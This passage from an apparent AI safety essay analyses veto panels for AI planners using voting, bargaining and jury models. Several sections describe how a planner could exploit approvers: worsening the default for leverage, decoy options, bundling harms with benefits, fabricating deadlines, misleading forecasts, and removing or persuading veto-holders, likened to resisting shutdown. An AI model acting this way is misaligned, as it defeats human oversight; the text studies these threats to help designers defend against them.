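The remaining reply restricts which preferences count. Cederborg suggests that the AI should take account of a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's welfare or the person consents to its use. Gregg could then not use his wish to see others punished to bargain or to justify a veto. It will often be hard to tell which preferences qualify, and Cederborg thinks giving people influence over preferences about themselves is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Another commenter would exclude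 fanatics, but noted that excluding anyone makes it harder for people to agree on what the AI should aim for.

Panel designers have more freedom, because they choose their approvers and can leave out any whose goal is to harm people. But an exactly opposed approver gains whenever its opposite loses, so it is always hostile to its opposite. When the null action is harmless, it can only block plans. If a failed vote gave it even a small chance of taking control, it would have the same kind of leverage as the fanatic.

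## Game models: how a planner can exploit its power to propose

A planner can also use a bad default as leverage without bargaining with anyone, because it decides which plans the approvers vote on. Economists and political scientists have studied this power mainly in referendums and legislatures. Their models show how much a planner can gain even when every approver votes honestly and nobody makes a side deal.

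### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Officials, such as a school superintendent, propose a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no spending. The officials want to spend as much as possible, and they know what the voters want.

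The same model describes a planner facing one approver. Suppose the outcome is a single number. The approver wants it to be as close to 1 as possible, so it accepts any plan whose outcome is at least as close to 1 as the default is. The planner wants the number to be as high as possible.

| Default | Approver accepts | Planner proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
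| 1 | only 1 | 1 |

If the approver's ideal point is *v* and the default *d* is below it, the planner can get an outcome of 2*v* − *d* approved, so a default that is worse for the approver gives the planner a higher outcome. If the default is at or above *v*, the planner can't raise the outcome. The approver never ends up worse off than under the default, so the basic guarantee holds. But with an ideal point of 1 and a default of 0, the planner gets an outcome of 2 and takes all the gain, because the approver is 1 away from its ideal both before and after the plan.

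If the gate at the reservoir were removed halfway through the repair, the low-water approver would accept a lake up to 67 metres high instead of 30.9, provided the repaired dam were tall enough to hold it.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must destroy an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend. As long as the new bridge is worth building, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same design and budget whatever the state of the old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters pass a budget that every one of them would like to cut.

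Rival proposals would take away the planner's advantage, since an approver that expects someone else to offer 1 can refuse 2. Designers also have to stop the planner from changing the default. In the model, the law usually sets the default and officials can't change it, but a planner that acts in the world may be able to make its own absence more harmful.

Improving the default helps too, even if this means giving the planner some freedom. Romer and Rosenthal find that voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking, because the fallback is then a modest budget instead of none. Likewise, the approver in the table does better if designers let the planner move the outcome from 0 to 0.5 without approval, because the planner then proposes 1.5 instead of 2. Romer and Rosenthal suspect that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget afresh, may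 strengthen the agencies for the same reason. Using complete shutdown as the null action has a similar drawback, because once people depend on a planner, the prospect of losing it entirely gives it more leverage than the prospect of a limited service.

### Approvers on both sides of the default

Suppose a second approver with an ideal point of 3 joins. From a default of 0, the first approver accepts anything from 0 to 2 and the second anything from 0 to 6. The planner proposes 2, as before. The second approver adds no restraint because it wants to move in the same direction as the planner and further than the first approver.

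If the default is 2, the first approver accepts outcomes from 0 to 2 and the second accepts outcomes from 2 to 4. Only 2 satisfies both, so the planner cannot change the outcome. The same is true of any default between their ideal points, 1 and 3, because every change moves the outcome further from one of them.

The default's position therefore matters as much as the approvers' disagreement. If both approvers' ideal points are on the same side of the default, the approver with the nearer ideal limits how far the planner can move the outcome, and a planner that wants to move it in that direction has room to exploit both. If the ideal points are on opposite sides, the planner can't move the outcome, whether it wants high values or low ones. This suits designers who don't know what the planner wants, but it keeps the default in place even if the default is bad.

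Designers could avoid deadlock by rationing vetoes. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a procedure by the economist Dennis Mueller in which each voter makes one proposal and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns striking off one option each. One option always remains, and it is never anyone's worst. More generally, with *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can block *mk*/*n* − 1 options, rounded up. Hervé Moulin proved that some option always survives under this rule.

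But a rationed veto no longer guarantees that each approver does at least as well as under the null action, and a planner that writes the list can exploit this. Suppose the null action is 2 and the planner adds 2.5 and 3.9. The approver with an ideal of 1 strikes off its worst option, 3.9, which the planner included only as a decoy. The approver with an ideal of 3 strikes off 2, which is slightly further from its ideal than 3.9 is. That leaves 2.5, which the first approver would have vetoed under unanimity. To prevent this, designers would have to let someone else write the list or bar approvers from striking off the null action, but the panel can deadlock again if they do the latter.

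### Keeping the approver's limits private

So far the planner has known exactly how much each approver will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer that lacks this knowledge. The default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and only the approver knows its own ideal point. The proposer may offer a menu from which the approver picks one option or none.

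Suppose the approver's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its own ideal. The average losses are then as follows.

| Planner's knowledge and offer | Planner's average loss | Approver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the ideal point and makes the best single offer | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't know it and makes the best single offer, 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
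| Doesn't know it and offers everything from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The approver refuses the single offer of 2/3 a third of the time. Offering the full menu is better for the planner because it avoids these refusals, and it gives the approver exactly what it wants. Kartik and colleagues prove that the full menu is the planner's best choice whenever the approver's ideal is less likely to lie near the planner's than near the default, or is equally likely to lie anywhere between them. When the two are more likely to agree, the planner offers fewer options because a veto is less likely, so an approver with a reputation for sympathy may get a worse choice than one with a reputation for hostility.

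This defence works only if the planner can't inspect or simulate the approver. Designers who want to read an approver's utility function, for instance to divide gains by a fixed rule, should hide it from the planner.

Refusals can also reveal the approver's limits. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) considers a decisive voter who is either easy or hard to satisfy. An agenda-setter with only one offer chooses between a proposal that passes either way and a more ambitious one that passes only if the voter is easy to satisfy. If the agenda-setter can make repeated offers, the voter might wait for a better one. In markets, such waiting can leave a seller with little power if it can't promise to keep prices up, a prediction known as the Coase conjecture. The paper finds that the prediction can fail when voters dislike extreme policies or hold their veto collectively,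 so approvers can't rely on getting a better proposal from a planner by waiting.

### Bundling

A planner can attach something the approvers want to something they would refuse. Suppose it wants to build a factory beside the reservoir, and the factory will poison the wells of a nearby village. The building work would put slight stress on the dam, so each approver would lose 0.5. The planner offers to include a minor repair.

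| Proposal | High-water approver gains | Low-water approver gains | Villagers gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory alone | −0.5 | −0.5 | −50 | blocked |
| Minor repair alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | passes |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 | passes |

The approvers' slight interest in the dam happened to protect the villagers, but a cheap repair was enough to outweigh it. Adding a benefit like this can also break a deadlock. If the approvers' ideal points are 1 and 3 and the default is 2, moving to 2.5 leaves the first approver worse off by 0.5. The planner can get that approver's consent by adding anything worth 0.5 to it.

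Separate votes would block the factory, because the approvers would pass the repair and reject the rest. Separate votes would also block the useful exchange of summer and winter water levels, unless the approvers could make a side deal. A planner might avoid separate votes by making the parts hard to separate, for example by having the factory pay for the repair. If a rival planner could offer the repair alone, the approvers would have a reason to reject the bundle, but only because they care about the dam. The villagers are safe from every bundle only if their utility function is a weighted sum of the approvers' utility functions.

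### Several rounds of proposals

A planner that can propose again after each vote has more ways to steer the result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a legislature in which each proposal that passes becomes the new default. The number of rounds is fixed, and only the final policy counts. Voters look ahead, and the agenda-setter can't commit to future proposals.

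In one of their examples, the planner and three voters rank four policies, here called A to D. The default is D.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A | B | C | D |
| Voter 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |

Under majority rule with three rounds, the planner proposes C, then B, then A, and each proposal passes. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they accept A in the last round. They also accept C in the first round, because the voters can see that accepting it will eventually lead to A, while rejecting it will leave the planner two rounds, enough to get to B. The group ends up with A, although all three voters would rather have kept D.

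Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the agenda-setter always gets its favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the agenda-setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when there are three or more issues to settle and voters judge each policy by its distance from their ideal. An agenda-setter with only one or two issues to settle can therefore gain by adding others, even one already settled to its liking.

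A unanimity rule blocks this exploit because Voter 1 likes D best and would refuse to leave it. In general, if every approver prefers a second plan to a first, and the first to the default, then every approver prefers the second plan to the default, so the planner could have proposed it at once. Unanimous preferences can't cycle the way majority preferences can, and extra rounds gain the planner nothing as long as approvers look ahead and only the policy changes between votes.

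Letting plans pass despite one refusal may reduce deadlock, but it can greatly weaken the constraint on a planner that can move benefits from one approver to another. Ali and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, when *q* of *n* votes are enough, the planner gets its favourite outcome within *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. With five approvers, this takes at most three rounds if plans need three votes, and at most five if they need four. The planner can take what one approver has and share it with the others, then do the same to another approver in the next round. If every approver has a veto, this proof no longer applies, and the planner has to compensate everyone who would otherwise lose.

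The deadline also matters. Earlier work that Ali and colleagues discuss shows that an agenda-setter has much less power when voters can keep reconsidering policies indefinitely. A planner may therefore benefit from inventing a deadline, and approvers should be suspicious of one that only the planner seems to need.

### A trap in two steps

Unanimity fails to protect approvers over several rounds if an accepted plan makes the null action worse for them. Suppose plan one gives each approver 1 but leaves half-finished work, so that each will lose 10 if the planner then does nothing. Plan two finishes the work, but each approver loses 9. An approver that looks only at immediate effects accepts plan one because it gains 1, then accepts plan two because losing 9 is better than losing 10. It approves both plans but ends up with a total of 1 − 9 = −8.

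Bewley's argument that approvers can't lose through a series of accepted changes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that they count everything that follows from each change. These approvers didn't count the later loss when they evaluated plan one. The result depends on how far ahead the approvers look and on whether the panel resets the default after each step or keeps comparing plans with the original situation.

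| | Default reset at each step | Default fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers judge each step alone | accept both plans, total −8 | accept plan one and refuse plan two, total −9 |
| Approvers look ahead | refuse plan one, total 0 | refuse plan one, total 0 |

Once short-sighted approvers are in the trap, fixing the default lowers their payoff by 1. But the planner has no reason to set the trap if its profit comes from plan two and it knows the approvers will refuse that plan. The approvers would have to keep to their policy even when doing so lowers their payoff, which is hard for agents that maximise expected utility.

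Approvers avoid the trap under either rule if they look far enough ahead, but one that looks five steps ahead will miss a cost that arrives at the sixth. In a simpler test, each approver works out before accepting a plan what doing nothing would be worth afterwards, including whatever the plan has already given it. It refuses if this is less than doing nothing is worth now. For plan one, the value afterwards is 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 now, so the approver refuses. If approvers apply this test at every step and judge correctly, they can stop at any time without being worse off than when they began. But the test would also block a repair that has to pass through a dangerous stage, unless the planner can make it safe to stop there.

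### When the planner knows more than the approver

An approver may not know enough to tell a good plan from a bad one. In an example from *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022), a policy maker must choose between a mild policy, an aggressive policy and the status quo. One of the two new policies suits the situation and is worth 1 to the policy maker, the other is worth −3, and the status quo is worth 0. The policy maker thinks the two new policies are equally likely to be the right one, so choosing one blindly has an expected value of −1.

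An adviser knows whether an aggressive or a mild policy is right, but doesn't care. It gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild policy and 0 from the status quo. Each policy is equally likely to be right, and the policy maker gets 1 from the right policy and 0 from the status quo. If the policy maker accepted every proposal, the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy, so its advice would be worthless. If the policy maker instead commits to accepting every mild proposal and vetoing half of the aggressive ones at random, the adviser expects 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie. If the adviser tells the truth, the policy maker expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.75, instead of 0.

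Hu and Lei prove that some veto rule of this kind is the best the less informed party can do when the adviser cares only about the decision. An ordinary approver would find the rule hard to follow, because it requires vetoing half of the aggressive proposals even though all of them are good if the adviser is honest. The veto rate also has to be exact. At 49 per cent the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy, and at 51 per cent it would always propose the mild one. Designers could set the rate correctly only if they knew how much the planner values each outcome. Even then, the planner would gain nothing from honesty and might still lie.

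Researchers disagree about when an uninformed veto is useful. According to Hu and Lei, Wouter Dessein found that it is better to let the informed party decide freely unless the conflict of interest is extreme, while Anthony Marino reached the opposite conclusion under different assumptions about preferences and beliefs. Tymofiy Mylovanov showed that a veto can do as well as the best possible set of limits on the adviser if the designer chooses the default. In safety work, designers add approvers because they don't trust the planner's goal, so the conflict may well be extreme, which would favour a veto even in Dessein's model. But if the planner's goal is nearly right, a badly informed panel could do more harm than good.

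### Opposed approvers as sources of information

Opposed approvers can also help an uninformed decision-maker by telling it different things. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two experts who know all the facts and advise in turn. Each wants to pull the decision away from what the decision-maker would choose with the same information. Consulting the second expert never helps if both pull in the same direction, but always helps if they pull in opposite directions. Even then, one statement from each isn't enough to reveal everything. Full revelation becomes possible if the debate continues and the experts can rebut each other, which approvers that only vote yes or no cannot do.

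The biases must also be moderate. In an earlier version by Krishna and Morgan (1999), a cabinet of extremists has no value. An approver that wants the lake as high as possible, whatever the facts, would give the same advice about a sound dam and a cracked one.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that full revelation is easier when the decision has several dimensions. Suppose people must choose a lake's water level and a repair budget. One expert agrees with them about the budget but wants a higher level than the facts justify. The other agrees about the level but wants too large a budget. People can ask the first expert about the budget and the second about the level. Neither expert can gain by lying, since neither can affect the part of the decision it wants to distort.

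This works because the experts' biases point in different directions without being exact opposites. According to *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, full revelation is possible if the experts report at the same time, everyone's loss grows with the square of the distance from an ideal point, and the experts' ideal points are *linearly independent*. For two experts, this means their ideal points don't lie on one line through the decision-maker's. If one expert wants the lake too high and the other wants it too low by the same amount, they fail the condition, and neither is unbiased about the lake. Exactly opposed approvers are good at blocking changes, but designers who want to learn from a panel should choose members who each disagree with the designers about something different.

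This kind of honesty needn't be fragile, even when practical limits restrict the available policies. In *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) allow for such limits and for a decision-maker who is unsure of the experts' biases. They prove that whenever full revelation is possible, it is also possible in a form where small deviations bring only small punishments, so an honest expert's slight mistake doesn't cause a disaster.

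The problem changes when experts can hide evidence but can't fake it. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), an expert who wants a high estimate reveals evidence above some threshold and hides the rest, while an expert with the opposite bias reveals evidence below a threshold. Together, they can therefore bring out strong evidence on either side. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises an older result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A listener who assumes the worst about anything an expert leaves out can force even one expert to disclose everything, and competition between experts can sometimes achieve the same with a less sceptical listener.

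Experts may also have to spend effort to find evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue that when pay can depend only on the decision, each side of a case should be given to a different person. A single investigator who finds evidence for both sides may leave the decision unchanged and earn nothing, so he has little reason to look for both. An advocate for one side does have a reason to search for that side's evidence.

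Kartik, Lee and Suen reach a less favourable conclusion about opposed experts in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. In their model, each expert has less reason to gather information when another is also gathering it, and a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. In a model by David Austen-Smith, described in the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), each expert receives an imperfect yes-or-no signal, and it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed. Opposition therefore helps most when experts already know the facts, can answer each other and have goals moderate enough that the facts still matter to them.

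### Influencing or removing the approvers

A planner that cannot get a clever proposal approved may gain by changing the panel. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that almost any goal gives a planner this incentive, just as it gives an AI a reason to resist a shutdown button. The argument applies to planners that treat the goal as settled, meaning they see no chance that an override would correct a mistake. Such a planner might remove the people who hold the veto, persuade them, become indispensable to them or comply, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

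A planner that cares about people's welfare can still have an incentive to neutralise their vetoes. It has a reason not to harm people, but it can make them less likely to use their veto without harming anyone. Even if its influence did harm the veto-holders, they may be a tiny part of the population it cares about. Suppose five people hold vetoes on behalf of 10 million. If the planner counts everyone's welfare equally, taking all the welfare of those five reduces the total by only 0.00005 per cent. A 1 per cent gain from neutralising them would far outweigh that loss.

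Clark concludes from this comparison that the share of people who hold the veto must be at least as large as the share of the goal that the planner would gain by capturing them. In the example, that means at least 100,000 people. The calculation assumes that the harm stays with the veto-holders and that the planner's best possible result is worth the same as the population's total welfare, which Clark stipulates without evidence. AI approvers whose welfare doesn't count in the planner's goal would not deter the planner in this way, however many there were.

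A planner that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes has a reason to keep them able to do so, and this reason doesn't weaken as the population grows. Clark regards this reason as the strongest answer to the problem. The argument also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, such as those Thornley proposes. Researchers dispute how many AI systems will treat their goals as settled, and the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

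A unanimity rule makes it harder for a planner to win approval by influencing the panel, because a planner that has won over four of five hostile approvers still can't act. The rule also has to say what happens when an approver is missing. If the remaining members can approve a plan without the missing one, the planner gains by removing the strictest member. If an absence counts as a refusal, removing a member doesn't help the planner unless it can also choose the replacement.

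*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which many people decide whether an AI agent may keep running. In each period, they contribute to a fund for the agent or to one against it. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributions count for more than a single contribution of the same total. If five supporters give 4 each, their score is 100, while one objector who gives 36 has a score of 36. The agent may keep running, even though the objector gave more than the supporters' combined 20.

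The agent has no vote and no money to contribute. It needs a minimum level of support, and a larger lead to start than to continue. Its permission is a licence to use a limited amount of computing power, and the licence expires at the end of the period. That amount cannot exceed an outside safety ceiling, which no contribution can raise.

These rules stop the agent from voting for itself, but it can still influence voters' opinions. People judge it partly by its past behaviour, so it has a reason to behave well while they are watching. It can also gain by pleasing many people slightly. Ten supporters who give 1 each produce a score of 100, enough to outweigh an objector who is badly harmed and gives 81 to oppose it. With a veto, that objector could stop the agent alone, so the agent would have to win over its strongest opponent.

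Chandra and colleagues call this manipulation the central open problem for their design. They restrict the design to agents whose effects people can reverse, and rely on the safety ceiling to guard against catastrophic or irreversible harm. The ceiling applies no matter how popular the agent becomes.

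## Evidence from human voters and juries

People have long voted under vetoes and unanimity rules, so researchers can measure the results. School budget votes in the United States show how much a bad default helps the officials who make the proposals, and jury experiments show how people vote when a single refusal blocks a decision. Human voters are an imperfect stand-in for AI approvers because a school district may have thousands of voters, few of them study the budget closely, and they can't sign binding contracts about how they will vote.

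### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts held budget referendums that closely match Romer and Rosenthal's model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If voters rejected the proposed budget, the district fell back on a default determined by the state constitution, which in many districts was too low to run the schools. Officials could hold up to six votes in a year. A few districts failed to pass a budget in time and had to close their schools for several months, so voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously.

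Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They compared districts with different defaults, allowing for family income, the tax cost of school spending and the number of pupils per household. They estimated that officials could exploit the threat of closure when the default was below $211 per pupil. Officials in districts just below that level proposed 14.3 per cent more than officials in districts just above it. For an average district, leaving out state aid, the difference is about $100 per pupil. These figures are for first proposals, but Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal had earlier found very similar effects in the budgets that voters passed.

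Among Oregon districts whose default was high enough to run the schools, a default 10 per cent higher went with a proposal about 1.8 per cent higher. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, in which officials know exactly what voters will accept and a better default leads to a smaller proposal. At that rate, a district with a default of about $430 would propose as much as one whose default was too low to run the schools. In Romer and Rosenthal's theory, a higher default can lead to a higher proposal when officials can't predict who will turn out to vote. Districts with generous defaults may also have been keener on school spending already, and a comparison between districts can't rule that out. The study therefore supports the claim that an intolerable default gives a proposer leverage, but not the claim that every small improvement in the default reduces it.

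A 1987 change in the law provides a better test. The default had often been zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least as many dollars as it had spent the year before. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that designers can weaken a planner by improving the null action.

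Large districts seem to have used their power more than small ones. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts relied on low defaults to get more spending between 1981 and 1986. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that among 544 New York districts in 1975–76, large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. This may be because voters in small districts know more about their schools.

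### What the voters didn't know

Oregon's districts also received state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked 97 per cent of it. Officials could therefore add the aid to the budget without cutting local taxes, which made their proposals about 30 per cent larger.

Voters' ignorance of the aid also strengthened the officials' threat. The aid would have arrived even if voters rejected the budget, so the true default was higher than they thought. Since the average grant alone was more than $211, nearly every district would have been above the line if voters had counted it. Much of the officials' leverage therefore came from voters' mistaken belief that the default was intolerable.

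This finding could easily carry over to AI approvers, because it depends on a false belief rather than human emotion. A planner that supplies the approvers' forecasts would have a reason to make the null action look worse than it is, so designers should get the forecast for that action from another source.

Stevens and Mason report that large districts in the 1980s instead used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. Voters' failure to notice the aid in 1971 may therefore not be typical.

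### Asking again

Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Officials rarely had to give up much after a defeat. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent.

Voters responded to the size of the request. According to Ladha and colleagues, asking for $50 too much per pupil cut the expected Yes vote on the first ballot from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent. But they found no clear evidence that officials learned from a defeat, and the officials' stubbornness usually worked.

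One reason is that different people voted the second time. In a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld surveyed, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, largely because more women with school-age children took part. Some voters may also have changed their minds as school closures came nearer. In some Oregon districts, the number of No votes fell even though turnout rose sharply.

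Turnout doesn't affect votes by AI approvers. An approver with fixed beliefs and goals would give the same answer each time it considered the same plan, but many AI systems give varying answers to the same question. If a bad plan has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time the planner submits it, and the votes are independent, it has a 47 per cent chance of passing at least once in six attempts. Designers could make a veto final for a plan and its close variants, although someone would have to decide what counts as a close variant.

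### Refusing an unfair offer

In the models, an approver accepts a plan that gives it nothing, as long as it loses nothing, but people often refuse such plans. Economists have studied this in the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. But in typical experiments, proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders refuse about half of the offers below 20 per cent.

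Proposers in the ultimatum game share money partly out of generosity. Many still give something when the second person has no right to refuse, but they usually give less. The rest of what they offer comes from a reasonable fear that the responder will reject an insulting offer. The game has only one responder and only money is at stake, so we can't infer from it how resentment would work on a panel with several vetoes.

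Resentment protects human responders because it makes their threat to refuse credible. An AI approver that follows the ordinary acceptance rule lacks this protection, but designers could substitute for it by requiring a minimum gain. In the earlier example with an ideal outcome of 1 and a default of 0, the planner could get 2 approved. If the approver instead refuses any plan that doesn't at least halve its distance from the ideal, the planner can get no more than 1.5. However, the approver will also refuse some harmless plans that benefit it only slightly.

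### Jurors who discount their own doubts

A unanimity rule can also fail when nobody is greedy and everyone wants the same result. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued this about juries that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, a single vote to acquit is enough for acquittal, so acquittal corresponds to the null action.

Their argument begins with the fact that a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, because any other vote to acquit would free the defendant anyway. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt should therefore ask what to believe if everyone else is convinced. The others' agreement may be strong enough evidence of guilt to outweigh the juror's own doubts. But if every juror reasons like this, they may all vote to convict while several of them privately think the defendant innocent.

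The same thing could happen with a plan to repair the dam. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and six approvers all want it to pass only if it is sound. Each gets an independent report that is right 70 per cent of the time, and five of them follow their reports. The sixth has an unfavourable report, but its vote matters only if the other five reports are favourable. With five favourable reports and one unfavourable one, the plan is about 97 per cent likely to be sound, so the sixth approver should accept it.

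They can't all ignore their reports, because then their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, an approver with a good report always accepts, and one with a bad report accepts with some probability *s*. Each approver then accepts a sound plan with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* and a flawed one with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. With *n* approvers, *s* must make the others' acceptance exactly balance one bad report:

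((0.7 + 0.3*s*) / (0.3 + 0.7*s*))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 / 0.3.

The table compares the result with majority rule, under which approvers have no reason to depart from their reports.

| Approvers | Votes needed | Accept despite a bad report | Flawed plan passes | Sound plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 31% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 0% | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 65% | 18.6% | 48.5% |
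| 12 | 7 | 0% | 3.9% | 11.8% |
| 12 | 12 | 82% | 20.7% | 47.8% |

With three approvers, unanimity lets fewer flawed plans through than majority rule does. With six or twelve, it lets more flawed plans through and blocks more good ones, and adding approvers makes a flawed plan more likely to pass. Feddersen describes the same danger for juries in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, saying that unanimity creates "perverse incentives" that can lead them to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones.

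### Testing the jury argument

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the argument in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put subjects in groups of three or six, required either a majority or a unanimous vote for the decision that stood for conviction, and let some groups deliberate first. Under the unanimity rule, many subjects voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

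The groups' decisions followed the theory less closely. Juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which people make mistakes, especially when a mistake barely lowers their payoff, and expect others to make them too.

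Under unanimity, one mistaken refusal blocks a decision, while a mistaken acceptance matters only if everyone else also accepts. Suppose that each of the six approvers in the table also refuses at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise votes as before. A flawed plan then passes 9.9 per cent of the time instead of 18.6, but a sound plan also passes less often, 27 per cent of the time instead of 51.5.

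Later experiments also found that people vote strategically. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt than earlier work, and found less strategic voting than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that subjects still voted strategically when they weren't told how reliable their evidence was, which is closer to a real trial.

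The jury argument applies to any approvers, human or not, that care about the result and can reason about one another's votes. AI approvers that do this more consistently than people might behave more as the theory predicts and lose the accidental protection that human error gives. Telling each approver to judge only by its own report would prevent this, but large panels would then approve almost nothing. A panel of twelve, for example, would approve a sound plan about 1.4 per cent of the time.

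It would be better to let approvers pool their evidence before they vote, since approvers with the same goal have no reason to lie about it. Having them vote in turn might not solve the problem. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed that the equilibrium in which jurors override their own evidence can also arise when they vote one after another. An approver should override its doubts less readily if the others share its sources or errors, because their agreement is then weaker evidence.

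Opposed objectives can reverse the argument. Suppose a plan will either raise or lower the lake, and each approver has some private evidence about which. The high-water approver's vote matters only if the low-water approver accepts, which suggests that the low-water approver expects the lake to fall. The high-water approver should therefore become more suspicious of the plan. Approvers are most at risk of dismissing their own doubts on matters where they want the same outcome, such as the safety of the dam.

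## Experiments with AI systems

Researchers have tested parts of the scheme with AI systems in separate studies. In one, language models could veto technical designs. In others, game-playing agents received penalties for side effects, panels of AI judges scored answers, or two AI systems argued before a weaker one. As of October 2026, no known experiment combines all the parts.

### Six modules with a veto

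*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a feasibility study from the banking group Santander, comes closest to testing this constraint. Six AI modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six designs for a *Byzantine consensus protocol*, a procedure that lets a network of computers agree even when some of them fail or send false information. Each module assessed the designs for a different quality: novelty, complete proofs, simplicity, resistance to attack, proof technique or efficiency. All six designs already met the same basic requirements, such as working whenever fewer than a third of the computers are faulty.

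| Rule | A design passes if | Designs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | no module vetoes it | 0 of 6 |
| Average score | the modules' scores average at least 0.6 out of 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Rule written by the modules | it survives several filters and a vote | 2 of 6 |
| The same rule, revised once | as above, with adjusted settings | 3 of 6 |

Every design received at least one veto when approval had to be unanimous. Modules that prioritized careful proofs rejected efficient designs, those that prioritized efficiency rejected designs with careful proofs, and those that prioritized simplicity rejected new mechanisms. When the modules' scores were averaged instead, every design passed because high scores offset low ones.

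After this deadlock, the researchers asked the modules to write a rule that would accept more designs. The rule drops any design if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. It also drops any design that falls too far short of some module's favourite. The rest go through rounds of voting in which the support they need gradually falls. A module can still block a design, but only with a specific objection that others can check, and the block lasts only until the module withdraws the objection or accepts a rebuttal. In effect, the modules decided how strong their own vetoes should be. It would be worth withholding that power from a safety panel, although here any revision needed the support of four of the six modules and had to pass a set of outside checks.

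The deadlock is weak evidence about how often a real panel would get stuck. The researchers ran each rule once, on designs they had chosen to provoke disagreement, and nobody could amend a design after a veto. The modules also judged each design against a fixed standard rather than comparing it with a null action, so they may have refused designs that an ordinary approver would accept. The study had no independent measure of which designs were good and didn't test manipulation or collusion.

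*VReAct* (2026) reports a pilot in which an AI agent planned how to answer a question and a single judge approved or rejected the plan. If the judge rejected it, the agent defaulted to tackling the question as a single task. The judge rejected all five plans it saw. Across the whole pilot, runs that followed a plan got the right answer in 1 of 12 attempts, while runs without a plan got it in 12 of 15. The rejections therefore probably helped, but a judge that rejected every plan would have done just as well, so the pilot doesn't show that this judge could recognise a good plan.

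### Penalties for side effects

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the approvers with a set of auxiliary goals and the veto with a penalty. An agent that takes action *a* in state *s* receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) × the sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, null)|,

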